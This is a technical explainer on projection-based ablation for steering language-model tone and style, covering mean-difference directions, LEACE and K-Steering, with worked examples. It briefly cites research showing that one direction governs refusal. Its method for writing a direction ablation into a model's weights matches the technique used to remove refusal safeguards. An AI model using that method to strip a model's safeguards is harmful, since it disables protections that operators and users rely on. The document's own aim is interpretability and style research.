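# Projection-based ablation for steering the tone and style of language models

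## What does it mean to project a direction out of a language model?

Projection-based ablation is a family of techniques for changing how a language model writes without retraining it. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists in stages, and uses the result to produce the next piece of text. Between stages, ablation removes one component of the numbers, ideally the one that makes the text sound cheerful or stiff, for example, and leaves the rest unchanged. The math is simple, but it is hard to know whether a trait like cheerfulness corresponds to a single component and what else is lost when that component is removed.

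### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer does two things. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), reworks each token's vector on its own. Both steps add their output to what is already there. In the notation of *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), slightly simplified, layer ℓ does this:

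h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. An activation is the vector that represents one token at one point inside the model, and ablation nearly always uses activations from the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats. A 200-token reply from an 80-layer model involves 16,000 of these sums, one per layer for each token, so there are many places to apply an edit. Because each layer only adds to the stream, a later layer can put back what an earlier edit removed.

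### Traits as directions

An activation with d numbers is an arrow in d-dimensional space. A direction is an arrow of length one in the same space, usually written r. The component of an activation h along r is how far h extends in that direction. It equals the dot product h·r, found by multiplying the matching entries of h and r and adding the results.

Ablation rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model stores a trait as a direction, and that the component along this direction records how much of the trait is present. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) still describes this as "hypothesized", even for emotion and sentiment, the traits with the longest record. Xu and Sheng (2026) tested the hypothesis on eight styles, including happy, sad, concise and poetic, in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction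 Editing*. Strengthening a style's direction made a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters adopt the style in about 95% of its replies, as judged by GPT-4. But these tests mostly involved strengthening a style. They show that the direction can produce a poetic reply, but not whether the model's own poetic writing depends on it.

The evidence on that point is better for sentiment. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) searched for a sentiment direction in five ways, using toy film reviews with positive or negative adjectives. In the first layer of the small GPT-2 model, the five methods found largely similar directions. The closest pair had a cosine similarity of 99.1% (100% means the same direction) and the most distant pair 72.6%, while a random direction had at most 2.4% similarity with any of them. Positive words were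 at one end of the direction and negative words at the other, with neutral words spread across a wide middle range. Ablating the sentiment direction in a model that was classifying real film reviews removed 76% of its above-chance accuracy. That is strong support for a sentiment direction, though about a quarter of the accuracy remained, and the task tested recognising sentiment in someone else's text rather than writing with a particular tone.

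### The projection formula

If a trait does correspond to a direction r, this is how to delete it:

h' = h − (h·r)r

Here h is the original activation, r is the direction, and h·r is a single number, the component of h along r. Multiplying r by that number gives the part of h that lies along r, and subtracting this part from h leaves the edited activation, h'. For example, if r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and h = (2, 1), then the component is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, the part along r is (1.2, 1.6), and h' is (0.8, −0.6). The component of h' along r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so applying the formula again changes nothing.

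This is directional ablation. The main alternative is additive steering, which adds the same multiple of a vector to every activation. *Angular Steering* (2025) sets the two side by side, and in the same symbols the additive version is

h' = h + αr

where α is a strength that the user chooses. A negative α pushes the text away from the trait. For the activation above, α = −2 has exactly the effect of ablation. Other activations fare differently under the same setting:

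| Component along r before the edit | After ablation | After adding −2r |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | 0 | −3 |

Ablation changes an activation in proportion to its component along r, so an activation with no such component stays the same. Addition moves every activation by the same amount, including those that had nothing to remove. *Angular Steering* notes that addition also needs tuning, whereas plain ablation has no strength to set. Ablation can still change ordinary text a lot if that text has a large component along r for reasons unrelated to the trait, because ablation removes that component too.

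Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and ablating it tests whether it is necessary. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies both tests to an 80-layer model's tendency to derail in its answers. Adding the direction produced the behaviour. Ablating it removed most of the derailments, leaving 9 in one half of the experiment and 5 in the other. In the control, ablating a random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 completions in one half and 44 of 50 in the other, but the behaviour remained. A change in wording therefore proves very little about an ablation, because almost any interference changes some words. To support a claim about tone, researchers need to measure tone and compare the result with that of ablating a random direction.

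### Which direction, what change, and where

The phrase "ablating cheerfulness" leaves three independent decisions open, though people often use it as if it named a single procedure.

Methods differ in how they find the direction r. Mean-difference ablation starts with the difference between the average activations of text with the trait and text without it. Gradient-based projection computes a new direction for each activation from the gradient of a classifier's score for the trait. A third approach uses gradient descent to learn a fixed direction based on its effect on the model's own outputs.

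Another choice is what to do with the component. The standard choice is to zero it. Reflection subtracts twice the component, h' = h − 2(h·r)r, which turns a component of 2 into −2 and keeps the activation's length. Xu and Sheng add or subtract a scaled copy of the component, and build this edit into the weight matrices through which each layer writes to the residual stream. Subtracting with a strength of 1 is ablation. Adding amplifies whatever a layer writes along r. This is meant to induce a style, but it isn't additive steering because the change is proportional to what the layer already writes along r.

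The component may also go to some value other than zero, and there is a good reason to consider it: zero need not be neutral. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, ran into this with a gender direction among word vectors. They found that *male* and *female* both had components on the female side of zero, with *female* further out. The midpoint between the two words was not at zero at all. The erasure method in *LEACE* (2023) allows for this by removing only an activation's deviation from the average. In the simplest one-direction case, with μ for the average activation, that amounts to

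h' = h − ((h − μ)·r)r

and every activation ends up with the average component. (The full method also takes account of correlations between dimensions, so as to disturb the activations as little as possible.)

The last choice is which layers and tokens to edit. *From Behavior to Mechanism* takes a direction from layer 40 and removes it at all 80 layers, because later layers could restore the component if only one layer were edited. An edit at one layer also changes the input to every later layer, so a direction fitted to the unedited model may not fit those layers. *LEACE* therefore fits each layer only after editing the ones before it. The choice of tokens can matter just as much. Tigges and colleagues found that ablating sentiment only at commas reduced their model's above-chance accuracy by 36%, nearly half of the total loss, apparently because the model collects a clause's sentiment at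 the punctuation.

A comparison between a mean-difference direction and a gradient-based one is therefore fair only if both experiments zero the component, or both reflect it, at the same layers and tokens. Otherwise a difference in results could come from the direction, the choice between zeroing and reflecting, or the choice of layers and tokens.

### Tone, style and capability

Tone is the attitude or feeling that a text conveys, such as cheerfulness, gloom, sarcasm or warmth. Style is broader and also includes the manner of expression, such as formality, length or the use of verse. Xu and Sheng even count the choice between Chinese and French as a style. Capability is the model's performance on whatever the edit was not meant to change, such as knowledge, reasoning and the content of ordinary answers. Researchers usually measure it with standard tests such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice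 exam questions.

The boundary between style and capability is less clear than these definitions suggest. Xu and Sheng derived their "concise" style from a prompt that asks for answers of 50 words or fewer. A 50-word answer leaves things out, so a grader who rewards detail will record a loss of capability, while another will record a successful change of style. Cheerfulness is easier to separate from capability because a cheerful answer and a flat one can contain the same facts.

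Removing a trait is also different from inducing its opposite. On a sentiment axis like the one Tigges and colleagues found, zeroing the component removes both positive and negative sentiment, so the text should come out neutral. Producing negative text requires pushing the component past zero. Tigges and colleagues did this with additive steering, adding increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction as the model continued an enthusiastic film review. The continuations became steadily more negative while staying fairly coherent. Reflection also pushes the component past zero, but it reverses the sign in either direction, so it would also turn a negative activation positive.

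For some traits, "removal" may not be well defined. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for methods of explaining model decisions, applies erasure only to its disease-detection data, where a symptom can be absent. It treats erasure as ill-defined for gender and occupation, where a change replaces one value with another. Cheerfulness seems more like a symptom, because a text can have none. Every text has some level of formality, so formality seems more like occupation, and someone has to decide which level counts as zero.

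### From word embeddings to generative models

The projection formula predates chat models and was used earlier on word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. These vectors picked up stereotypes from their training text. Bolukbasi and colleagues took a 300-dimensional embedding trained on Google News, computed the differences between ten word pairs such as *she* and *he*, and extracted the main direction, g, that the differences shared. They then split each word vector w into a gender part, (w·g)g, and a remainder. For words that should be neutral, such as *nurse*, they removed the gender part and rescaled the remainder to length one. They left words that are gendered by definition unchanged. This method depended on a list of neutral words, and there is no such list for a generative model, because the same token may carry a trait in one sentence and not in the next.

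*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) showed that a classifier could still recover gender from other directions after one was projected out, and proposed iterative nullspace projection. This method trains a linear classifier to detect the attribute, projects out the direction the classifier relies on, and repeats this on what is left until no linear classifier does better than guessing. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. Language models are also nonlinear, so they may still be able to use an attribute that linear classifiers can no longer detect.

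Running many rounds also damages the model. According to *LEACE*, 20 rounds on BERT, an older language model, removed 360 dimensions without fully erasing parts of speech, and applying the method at several layers turns a transformer's output into gibberish. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that a single projection along the difference between two group averages removed gender as well as 10 to 15 rounds did. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found both this single projection and LEACE more targeted than the iterative method, which also makes random changes.

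Meanwhile, researchers had begun applying projection to running models rather than stored vectors. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) used iterative projection to remove a property such as part of speech from a language model's internal vectors, then tested whether its word predictions got worse. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) applied projection at every step as GPT-2 generated text. Full-strength projection produced the fairest text but the poorest language, a trade-off that has recurred in later work. In one setting, on a test of religious stereotypes, full projection cut the language-modelling score from 88.46 to 82.83, while a version that adjusted its strength token by token scored 89.13. Human readers noticed little difference, and their fairness ratings rose only from 3.93 to 4.00 out of 5.

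Most of the present toolkit existed by 2023. That year, *Shielded Representations* replaced the linear classifier with a neural network and projected along its gradient, a forerunner of gradient-based projection. Tigges and colleagues ablated sentiment inside generative models, and *LEACE* extended erasure to every layer of models with up to 30 billion parameters. In *LEACE*, deleting part-of-speech information raised the prediction error of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69, so the harm came from the information the part-of-speech directions carried rather than the number deleted. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported that one direction largely governs whether a chat model declines a request. Much of the testing since then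 has concerned refusal, with less on tone and style.

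## How does mean-difference ablation work?

In mean-difference ablation, the r in the projection formula is the average activation on text with a trait minus the average on comparable text without it, scaled to length one. The method needs no training, only a few hundred or a few thousand runs of the model.

### Collecting the two sets of text

For tone, the simplest approach is to give the model the same prompts twice, once with a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's message) asking for a cheerful tone and once without that instruction. Xu and Sheng built their style directions this way. If "How do I boil an egg?" appears in both runs, the egg-related content in the activations adds about equally to both averages and mostly cancels in the subtraction. If the cheerful set were instead holiday letters and the plain set were tax guidance, the difference would partly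 be a direction for holidays, and ablation would remove that as well.

Even with matched prompts, only one of the two runs contains an extra instruction, so the difference may partly reflect the presence of an instruction rather than cheerful writing. *Centered Ablation* (2026) avoids this by using finished stories. Its calibration set has 120 stories for each of four emotions. Each story implies its emotion without naming it and appears as the assistant's reply to a request for a short story. The paper compares the happy stories with the sad, angry and frightened ones, so both sides share a genre and a range of topics.

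The comparison set also determines what the direction means. Comparing happy stories with neutral text gives a direction that includes emotion in general, while comparing them with other emotional stories gives a narrower one. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, wanted a direction for pain specifically, so they compared five kinds of painful situation with five controls, most of which shared one property with pain, such as threat, bodily sensation or negative emotion. They then "denoised" the direction by projecting out the main ways the control sentences varied among themselves. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) uses neutral text to do something similar for eight emotions.

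### Choosing which tokens to read

Each run produces an activation for every token at every layer, so researchers must choose which to average. They can use the last token before the reply, where the activation already reflects what the model is about to write, or tokens from the reply itself. *Centered Ablation* skips the first eight tokens of each story and samples 16 activations from the rest. Tagliabue and colleagues ended each sentence with "I feel:" and used the activation at the final token, because this separated pain from the controls more clearly than the other endings they tried.

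The choice of tokens can change the direction almost completely. In *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), an empathy direction found while three models were reading had a cosine similarity of 0.13 to 0.20 with a direction taken from response tokens, so the two were close to perpendicular. Ablating the response-token direction at every layer and token changed a judge's empathy score by at most 0.03 compared with ablating random directions, even though response tokens seem the natural choice for changing how a model writes. The test used only 15 examples.

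### From two averages to one direction

Write μ₊ for the average activation with the trait and μ₋ for the average without it. The direction is

r = (μ₊ − μ₋) / |μ₊ − μ₋|

where the vertical bars stand for length. Suppose activations have only three numbers, the cheerful average is (4, 3, 2) and the plain average is (1, −1, 2). The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Now take a single activation, (5, 0, 2). Its component along r is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 3. The part to remove is 3r = (1.8, 2.4, 0), which leaves (3.2, −2.4, 2). The same calculation for the two averages gives this:

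| Activation | Component along r | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Single activation (5, 0, 2) | 3 | (3.2, −2.4, 2) |
| Cheerful average (4, 3, 2) | 4.8 | (1.12, −0.84, 2) |
| Plain average (1, −1, 2) | −0.2 | (1.12, −0.84, 2) |

The third number never changes, because it is the same in both averages. The edit makes the two averages identical, almost entirely by moving the cheerful one. The plain average barely moves because its component was already close to zero. In real models, that component is often not so close to zero. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that zeroing a component may not leave the activation at a meaningful point, which is why there are centred versions of the edit.

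Averages take little computation, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues note that a few outliers can pull an average, and the direction computed from it, away from most of the activations. If one of 100 cheerful replies consists entirely of emoji, its activation shifts the average by a hundredth of its distance from the average of the other 99, which matters if that distance is very large.

### Choosing the layer on held-out prompts

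Each combination of layer and token position gives its own mean difference, so reading five positions in an 80-layer model produces 400 candidate directions. Some will look good by luck on the prompts that produced them, so researchers use other prompts to choose among them.

Arditi and colleagues computed their averages from 128 prompts of each kind and kept 32 of each for validation. They looked for a direction that weakened the behaviour when ablated, produced it when added, and otherwise changed the model's output as little as possible. The equivalent test for tone is to generate replies with each candidate direction removed and have a judge rate their cheerfulness and content.

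It takes less compute to choose the layer where the component along r best separates the two sets of text. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random text with the trait scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tagliabue and colleagues chose their layer by AUROC on held-out sentences. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* averages each emotion's AUROC over three neighbouring layers, gives extra weight to the emotions with the lowest scores, and favours layers that do well on both of its validation datasets. These steps guard against choosing a layer because of one lucky score.

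However, the layer where a trait is easiest to detect may not be the layer where removing it has the most effect. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, studied small pretrained models that had learned tasks such as tracking brackets. In every model, the layer where a classifier predicted the answer best came several layers after the layer where ablation did the most damage. Tracking brackets is very different from tone, but the result is a good reason to choose the layer by the effect of ablation when it is practical to generate hundreds of test replies.

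### Removing the direction at every layer and token

Once researchers have chosen r, the standard procedure is to remove it throughout the model. Arditi and colleagues took r from one layer and one token position, but zeroed the component along it in every layer, after attention and again after the MLP, for every token in the prompt and the reply.

Editing a single layer is often not enough, because later layers can add the cheerful component back. In the running example, the edited activation (3.2, −2.4, 2) has no component along r. If the next layer adds (1.2, 1.6, 0.5), the sum is (4.4, −0.8, 2.5), which has a component of 2 along r. Removing it requires another edit.

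A layer can write a component along r even when its input has none, because other directions in the activation also carry evidence of cheerfulness. For example, an edit along one direction doesn't remove the information that a word is "wonderful" or that an instruction asks for an upbeat tone. The MLP can compute the missing component from such evidence. If the edit covers only some tokens, attention can also copy the component from the unedited ones.

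Removing a separate direction at each layer can leave much of a given direction in place, even though it seems more precise. When Tagliabue and colleagues did this, the component along the pain direction they were measuring fell by only about 40%, because the directions they removed differed from the one they measured. Removing one fixed direction from the whole model brought that component to zero at every layer. However, a fixed direction may serve a different function at other layers. A direction that tracks cheerfulness at layer 40 might have little to do with tone at layer 3, but the edit removes it from both.

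### Linear guardedness

In the example, both averages became (1.12, −0.84, 2). The averages always become identical when r is the normalised difference between them, because the whole difference lies along r and ablation removes everything along r.

Ablation therefore gives the activations a property called linear guardedness. A linear classifier predicts whether the text is cheerful from w·h + b, a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation h plus a constant b. Activations linearly guard a trait if, for every convex loss, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess. Convex losses include squared loss and logistic loss, the usual training objectives for linear classifiers. *LEACE* proves that a trait is linearly guarded if and only if the class averages are equal.

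The calculation for squared loss shows why. Suppose half the texts are cheerful, with label 1, and half are plain, with label 0. The best constant guess is 0.5, which a classifier makes by setting w to zero and b to 0.5. It can do better only if some small change to w reduces the average loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to w at this point is

−½(μ₊ − μ₋)

Before ablation the gradient is (−1.5, −2, 0), so shifting w towards (3, 4, 0) reduces the loss, and the classifier starts to learn the cheerful direction. After ablation the gradient is zero. Because the loss is convex, this point is a minimum, so no choice of w and b does better than guessing. For logistic loss the ½ becomes ¼ and the argument is otherwise the same.

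Mean-difference ablation can remove a trait more completely than ablating a direction that a classifier has learned. In Jiang's example, a model stores a trait twice, so the activation is (1, 1) for cheerful text and (0, 0) for plain text. A classifier can separate the two perfectly using only the first number. Ablating its direction, (1, 0), turns the cheerful activation into (0, 1), and a new classifier can use the second number instead. The difference between the averages is (1, 1), which covers both copies, so ablating along it turns both activations into (0, 0). Ravfogel and colleagues needed repeated rounds of projection because they were removing classifier directions. When Jiang ablated one classifier direction, a new classifier came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

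The guarantee depends on using the exact difference between the averages. If denoising changed r in the example from (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0, 1, 0), ablation would leave a difference of (3, 0, 0) between the averages, which a linear classifier could use to detect the trait. Denoising may still be worthwhile despite losing the guarantee, because it can spare unrelated features.

### What linear guardedness leaves open

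*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that guardedness holds for the activations used to fit the edit but not automatically for new ones. The averages of another hundred cheerful and plain texts will differ slightly from the first averages, and part of that difference will lie outside r. Guardedness also doesn't automatically carry over when researchers apply one direction at every layer, because the averages came from a single layer of the unedited model.

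Guardedness doesn't rule out an accurate linear rule, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. Suppose that, after ablation, some other number in the activation is −1, −1, −1 and 3 for four cheerful texts, and 1, 1, 1 and −3 for four plain ones. Both averages are zero, so logistic regression learns nothing from it, but the rule "negative means cheerful" is right for six of the eight texts. He et al. make the same point about AUROC. A classifier trained to the optimum with logistic loss has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, but other linear scores can do better.

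Mean-difference ablation can leave non-linear information about a trait fully intact. Suppose two of the remaining numbers are equally often (1, 1) or (−1, −1) in cheerful text, and equally often (1, −1) or (−1, 1) in plain text. Both averages are (0, 0), but multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every cheerful text and −1 for every plain one. A linear classifier can't multiply its inputs together, but a transformer's MLP layers can approximate the multiplication. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit could hide a trait from every non-linear classifier without damaging the activations, unless we know in detail how the data arose. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) finds that information about an erased concept may leak even through a simple log-linear classifier trained for another task.

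Two groups of activations can also have the same average but different shapes. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, show that shifting activations by the mean difference is the ideal way to turn one group into the other only if both are bell-shaped clouds with the same spread. They argue that real activations often form clusters. If playful and warm replies are separate clusters within the cheerful set, the average difference between cheerful and plain text may fit neither. Their plots of activations from two models, coloured by cluster, are weak evidence of clustering because their method always produces the number of clusters it is set to find. They also found that prompts in the same cluster had related content, which is more useful evidence.

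A trait can also remain detectable within subgroups. In the chest X-rays studied by He and colleagues, the presence of a chest tube is strongly associated with the diagnosis. After LEACE had matched the overall averages, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. They prove that when two properties are associated, a linear edit can't remove the linear signal for one both overall and within each level of the other without also destroying the linear signal for the other. This is another reason to use matched prompts for tone, because topic and tone aren't associated if every topic appears equally often in cheerful and plain form.

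Ablating a trait's direction may not change a model's behaviour, because a trait can be readable from activations without affecting what the model writes. Tagliabue and colleagues removed the pain direction completely and found that 24 of 25 models replied to hostile messages essentially as before. However, the models had shown no distress before the edit, so there was little for the ablation to remove. The exception was the smallest chat model, Gemma 2 2B, which treated insults as jokes in up to 26 of 100 replies, compared with none before the edit or after the removal of a random direction.

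Behaviour can also change while the information remains. On one of Jiang's bracket tasks, ablating a classifier's direction reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third, but a new classifier could still read the answer as well as before. The model had apparently relied on one copy of the information while another remained. A change in tone therefore doesn't prove that the edit erased the information about tone, and the tone may not change even when an erasure test succeeds.

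### How LEACE makes a smaller change

Ordinary ablation is one of many edits that make the two averages coincide, but it usually isn't the one that changes the activations least. It removes the whole component along r, including any part that comes from something other than the trait. LEACE estimates that other part from the correlations between the numbers in an activation, and keeps it.

An example from *LEACE* has just two numbers per activation. To make it concrete, let the first number be the topic, 1 for holidays and −1 for taxes, and let the second be topic plus tone, where tone is 1 for cheerful and −1 for plain. All four combinations are equally common:

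| Text | Activation | After ordinary ablation | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful, holidays | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Plain, holidays | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Cheerful, taxes | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Plain, taxes | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The cheerful average is (0, 1) and the plain average is (0, −1), so r = (0, 1). Ordinary ablation sets the second number to zero, which erases the tone but also the topic information in that number. LEACE sets the second number equal to the first, which subtracts only the tone. Both methods give cheerful and plain texts on the same topic identical activations. Ordinary ablation moves the activations by an average squared distance of 2, and LEACE moves them by 1.

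For a trait with two classes, the general formula simplifies to

h' = h − (v·(h − μ))δ

where μ is the overall average activation and δ is the difference between the two class averages. LEACE moves each activation along the same line as ordinary ablation, but it uses a different vector, v, to decide how far. To get v, multiply δ by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the activations vary together, and then rescale the result so that v·δ = 1. In the example v is (−1, 1) when δ is scaled to (0, 1), so the amount to remove is the second number minus the first, which is the tone.

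Mathematicians call this an oblique projection, because the activation no longer moves at right angles to the set of points where it can land. *LEACE* proves that, of all the edits that multiply the activation by a matrix, add a constant and prevent linear classifiers from detecting the trait, this one makes the smallest average squared change to the activation. When this edit was used to remove gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, linear classifiers predicted the person's gender no better than guessing, and accuracy at predicting their profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

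The difference can be large inside a generative model. In the part-of-speech experiment on LLaMA, LEACE raised the prediction error to 1.73 bits per byte, while a method that uses an ordinary perpendicular projection raised it to 3.24. That method also leaves out LEACE's correction for the average, so the oblique projection may not explain the whole gap. Removing one tone should do much less harm with either method, because the experiment removed several directions and a model uses parts of speech to predict almost every word.

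LEACE needs enough text to estimate the covariance matrix, which has millions of entries when activations have thousands of numbers. It is also an oblique projection, so unlike an ordinary projection, it can lengthen an activation. At some layers of some models, repeated LEACE edits made activations grow until the computation failed. Blending LEACE with an ordinary projection fixed this. The blend keeps the guarantee because both edits make the averages equal.

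### Building the edit into the weights

Directional ablation can be applied as extra code that runs while the model generates text, or as a permanent change to the model's weights. At full strength, both give the same result.

Each attention or MLP step ends by multiplying some internal vector a by an output matrix W and adding the result, Wa, to the residual stream. To remove the component of this output along r, subtract r(r·Wa). Writing rᵀ for r laid out as a row, this gives

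Wa − rrᵀWa = (I − rrᵀ)Wa

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The matrix I − rrᵀ does the projection, and it can be multiplied into W once, in advance:

W' = (I − rrᵀ)W

This applies the projection formula to each column of W. A column of (5, 0, 2) becomes (3.2, −2.4, 2), as the activation did earlier.

The whole model then behaves identically in both versions if the embedding matrix, which turns each token into its first activation, has no component along r, because the stream then starts with none. At each step, the activation version adds Wa to the incoming stream h and projects the sum, giving (I − rrᵀ)(h + Wa). If h has no component along r, the projection leaves it unchanged, so the result is h + (I − rrᵀ)Wa = h + W'a, which is what the model with edited weights computes. Both versions therefore pass the same activation to the next step, again with no component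 along r, and the same argument applies at every step through the last layer.

For exact equivalence, Arditi and colleagues list everything that writes to the residual stream:

- the token embedding matrix
- the positional embedding matrix, if the model has one
- the attention output matrix in every layer
- the MLP output matrix in every layer
- any bias, or constant vector, added along with these outputs

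All of these need the same r. The derivation also assumes that each output is added directly to the stream. If a model first rescales the output's individual numbers, the rescaling can bring back a component along r.

A weight edit fully removes the direction r only if it covers every matrix that can write along it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes edits to the attention and MLP output matrices at three layers of a larger model. This removes r exactly from what those six matrices write, but every other layer can still write along it. A simple check is to measure the component along r at each layer while the edited model generates text, as Tagliabue and colleagues did. If the edit is complete, that component should be zero at every layer, apart from rounding error.

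The weight edit adds no computation when the model runs, and it works in any software that can load the model. The activation edit is easier to switch off, and it can apply to only the reply or only some layers.

### Why the two forms differ at partial strength

To reduce cheerfulness rather than remove it, one can subtract only a fraction α of the component, using h' = h − α(h·r)r on the activations or W' = (I − αrrᵀ)W on the weights. These two edits agree only when α is 0 or 1.

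The weight edit scales each contribution to the stream once, as the model writes it. The activation edit scales the whole running sum, so it reduces early contributions again at every later layer. Suppose the embedding and each of three layers would write 8 units along r, and that the software edits the stream once after each of these steps. With α = 0.5, the component along r develops as follows:

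| Point in the model | No edit | Weight edit | Activation edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| After layer 1 | 16 | 8 | 6 |
| After layer 2 | 24 | 12 | 7 |
| After layer 3 | 32 | 16 | 7.5 |

The weight edit leaves half of the original component at every point. The activation edit leaves half at first but less than a quarter by the end, and however many layers follow, the component never exceeds 8. If c₀ is the embedding's contribution and c₁ to c_L are those of L layers, the final components are

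weight edit: (1 − α)(c₀ + c₁ + … + c_L)

activation edit: (1 − α)^(L+1) c₀ + (1 − α)^L c₁ + … + (1 − α) c_L

This compounding makes even a mild activation edit severe in a deep model. With α = 0.1, 80 successive edits leave about 0.02% of an early contribution, whereas the weight edit leaves 90%. (In practice the contributions also change, because each layer receives a different input after the edit.)

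With reflection (α = 2), the weight edit in the same example gives −8, −16, −24 and −32, which reverses the original value at every point. Reflecting the stream after each step instead gives −8, 0, −8 and 0, because every second contribution cancels the reversed one before it.

Amplification also compounds if it is applied to the running sum. Increasing the component by half at each of 80 layers would multiply an early contribution by about 100 trillion, while the same change to the weights multiplies it by 1.5. To match a partial weight edit with activations, the software has to scale the component in each attention and MLP output before adding that output to the stream, without scaling the running sum itself.

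## How does gradient-based projection work?

Gradient-based projection computes a direction for each activation, instead of using one fixed direction as mean-difference ablation does. It uses the direction in which a small classifier's score for the unwanted tone rises fastest from that activation. The main example for tone and style is K-Steering, which Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Linear Steering*. Its general version moves activations toward some tones and away from others. A one-step version, which the paper calls projection removal, only removes tones.

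### Training the classifier

The language model produces its own training data. According to Luke Marks's earlier blog post on K-Steering, GPT-4o wrote questions that make sense in any of six tones: helpful, expert, casual, cautious, empathetic and concise. The language model then answered them under system prompts that each specified one tone. (The instructions for the casual tone were to use slang, contractions and perhaps emojis.) The requested tone became the label for the activation at the last token of the reply, even if the reply came out in a different tone. The paper's own set of tone questions, ToneBank, has 1,184. A companion set, DebateMix, has 978 questions for ten styles of argument, such as analogy and moral framing.

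The classifier is a small neural network with two hidden layers:

f(a) = W₃σ(W₂σ(W₁a + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Here a is an activation, and the classifier learns the matrices W and the constant vectors b. The function σ, or ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Each hidden layer has 256 units, and the output has one raw score, or logit, for each tone. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Training makes 30 passes through the data, adjusting the classifier to give the correct tone a high probability. The language model's weights stay the same throughout.

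Oozeer and colleagues train the classifier only on final tokens but apply it to every token. The final token's activation can reflect the whole reply, while a token near the start, or in the user's question, may have a very different activation. The formula still gives a gradient for such a token, but that gradient may be unrelated to tone.

### From score to edited activation

To remove one or more tones, the software runs the activation a through the classifier and averages the logits of the unwanted tones. It then computes v, the gradient of this average with respect to a. Each entry of v is the rate at which the average changes as the corresponding number in a increases. Computing v requires a backward pass through the small classifier but not the language model.

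The edit is

a' = a − 2(a·v)/(v·v) v

If r is v scaled to length one, this becomes a' = a − 2(a·r)r, the reflection formula from earlier. The factor of 2 reverses the component along r, because

a'·r = a·r − 2(a·r) = −(a·r)

and it leaves the length unchanged, because

|a'|² = |a|² − 4(a·r)² + 4(a·r)² = |a|²

This operation is a Householder reflection. It produces the mirror image of a in the plane through zero at right angles to v, so the name "projection removal" is slightly misleading.

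The size of the gradient has no effect on the edit, because the formula divides it out. A gradient of (0.001, 0) gives the same reflection as a gradient of (1, 0), so the edit is just as large where the score hardly responds to the activation. The general version of K-Steering instead subtracts α times the gradient of a loss, so a small gradient produces a small change. Unlike projection removal, it requires someone to choose α. In one test on Llama 3.2 3B, the best value was 0.7 at layer 4 and 25 at layer 27.

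A lower logit doesn't guarantee a lower probability for the unwanted tone, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a classifier has two tones, cheerful (unwanted) and plain, and an edit lowers the cheerful logit from 3 to 1 and the plain logit from 2 to −1. The gap grows from 1 to 2, so the probability of "cheerful" rises from 73% to 88%. Projection removal accounts only for the unwanted tones' logits, so it doesn't prevent this.

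### How the direction varies

A classifier with two hidden units is enough to show why the direction changes. Suppose the cheerfulness score is

max(0, x) + max(0, y)

where x might record excitement and y might record warmth. Either one makes a text cheerful. When x is positive and y is negative, only x affects the score, so the gradient is (1, 0). When both are positive, it is (1, 1). The table compares edits along the gradient with ablation of the fixed direction (1, 1), scaled to length one:

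| Activation | Score | Gradient | Score after zeroing along the gradient | Score after reflecting along the gradient | Score after zeroing along (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 2 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (−1, 2) | 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (2, 3) | 5 | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (−1, −2) | 0 | (0, 0) | no edit | no edit | 0.5 |

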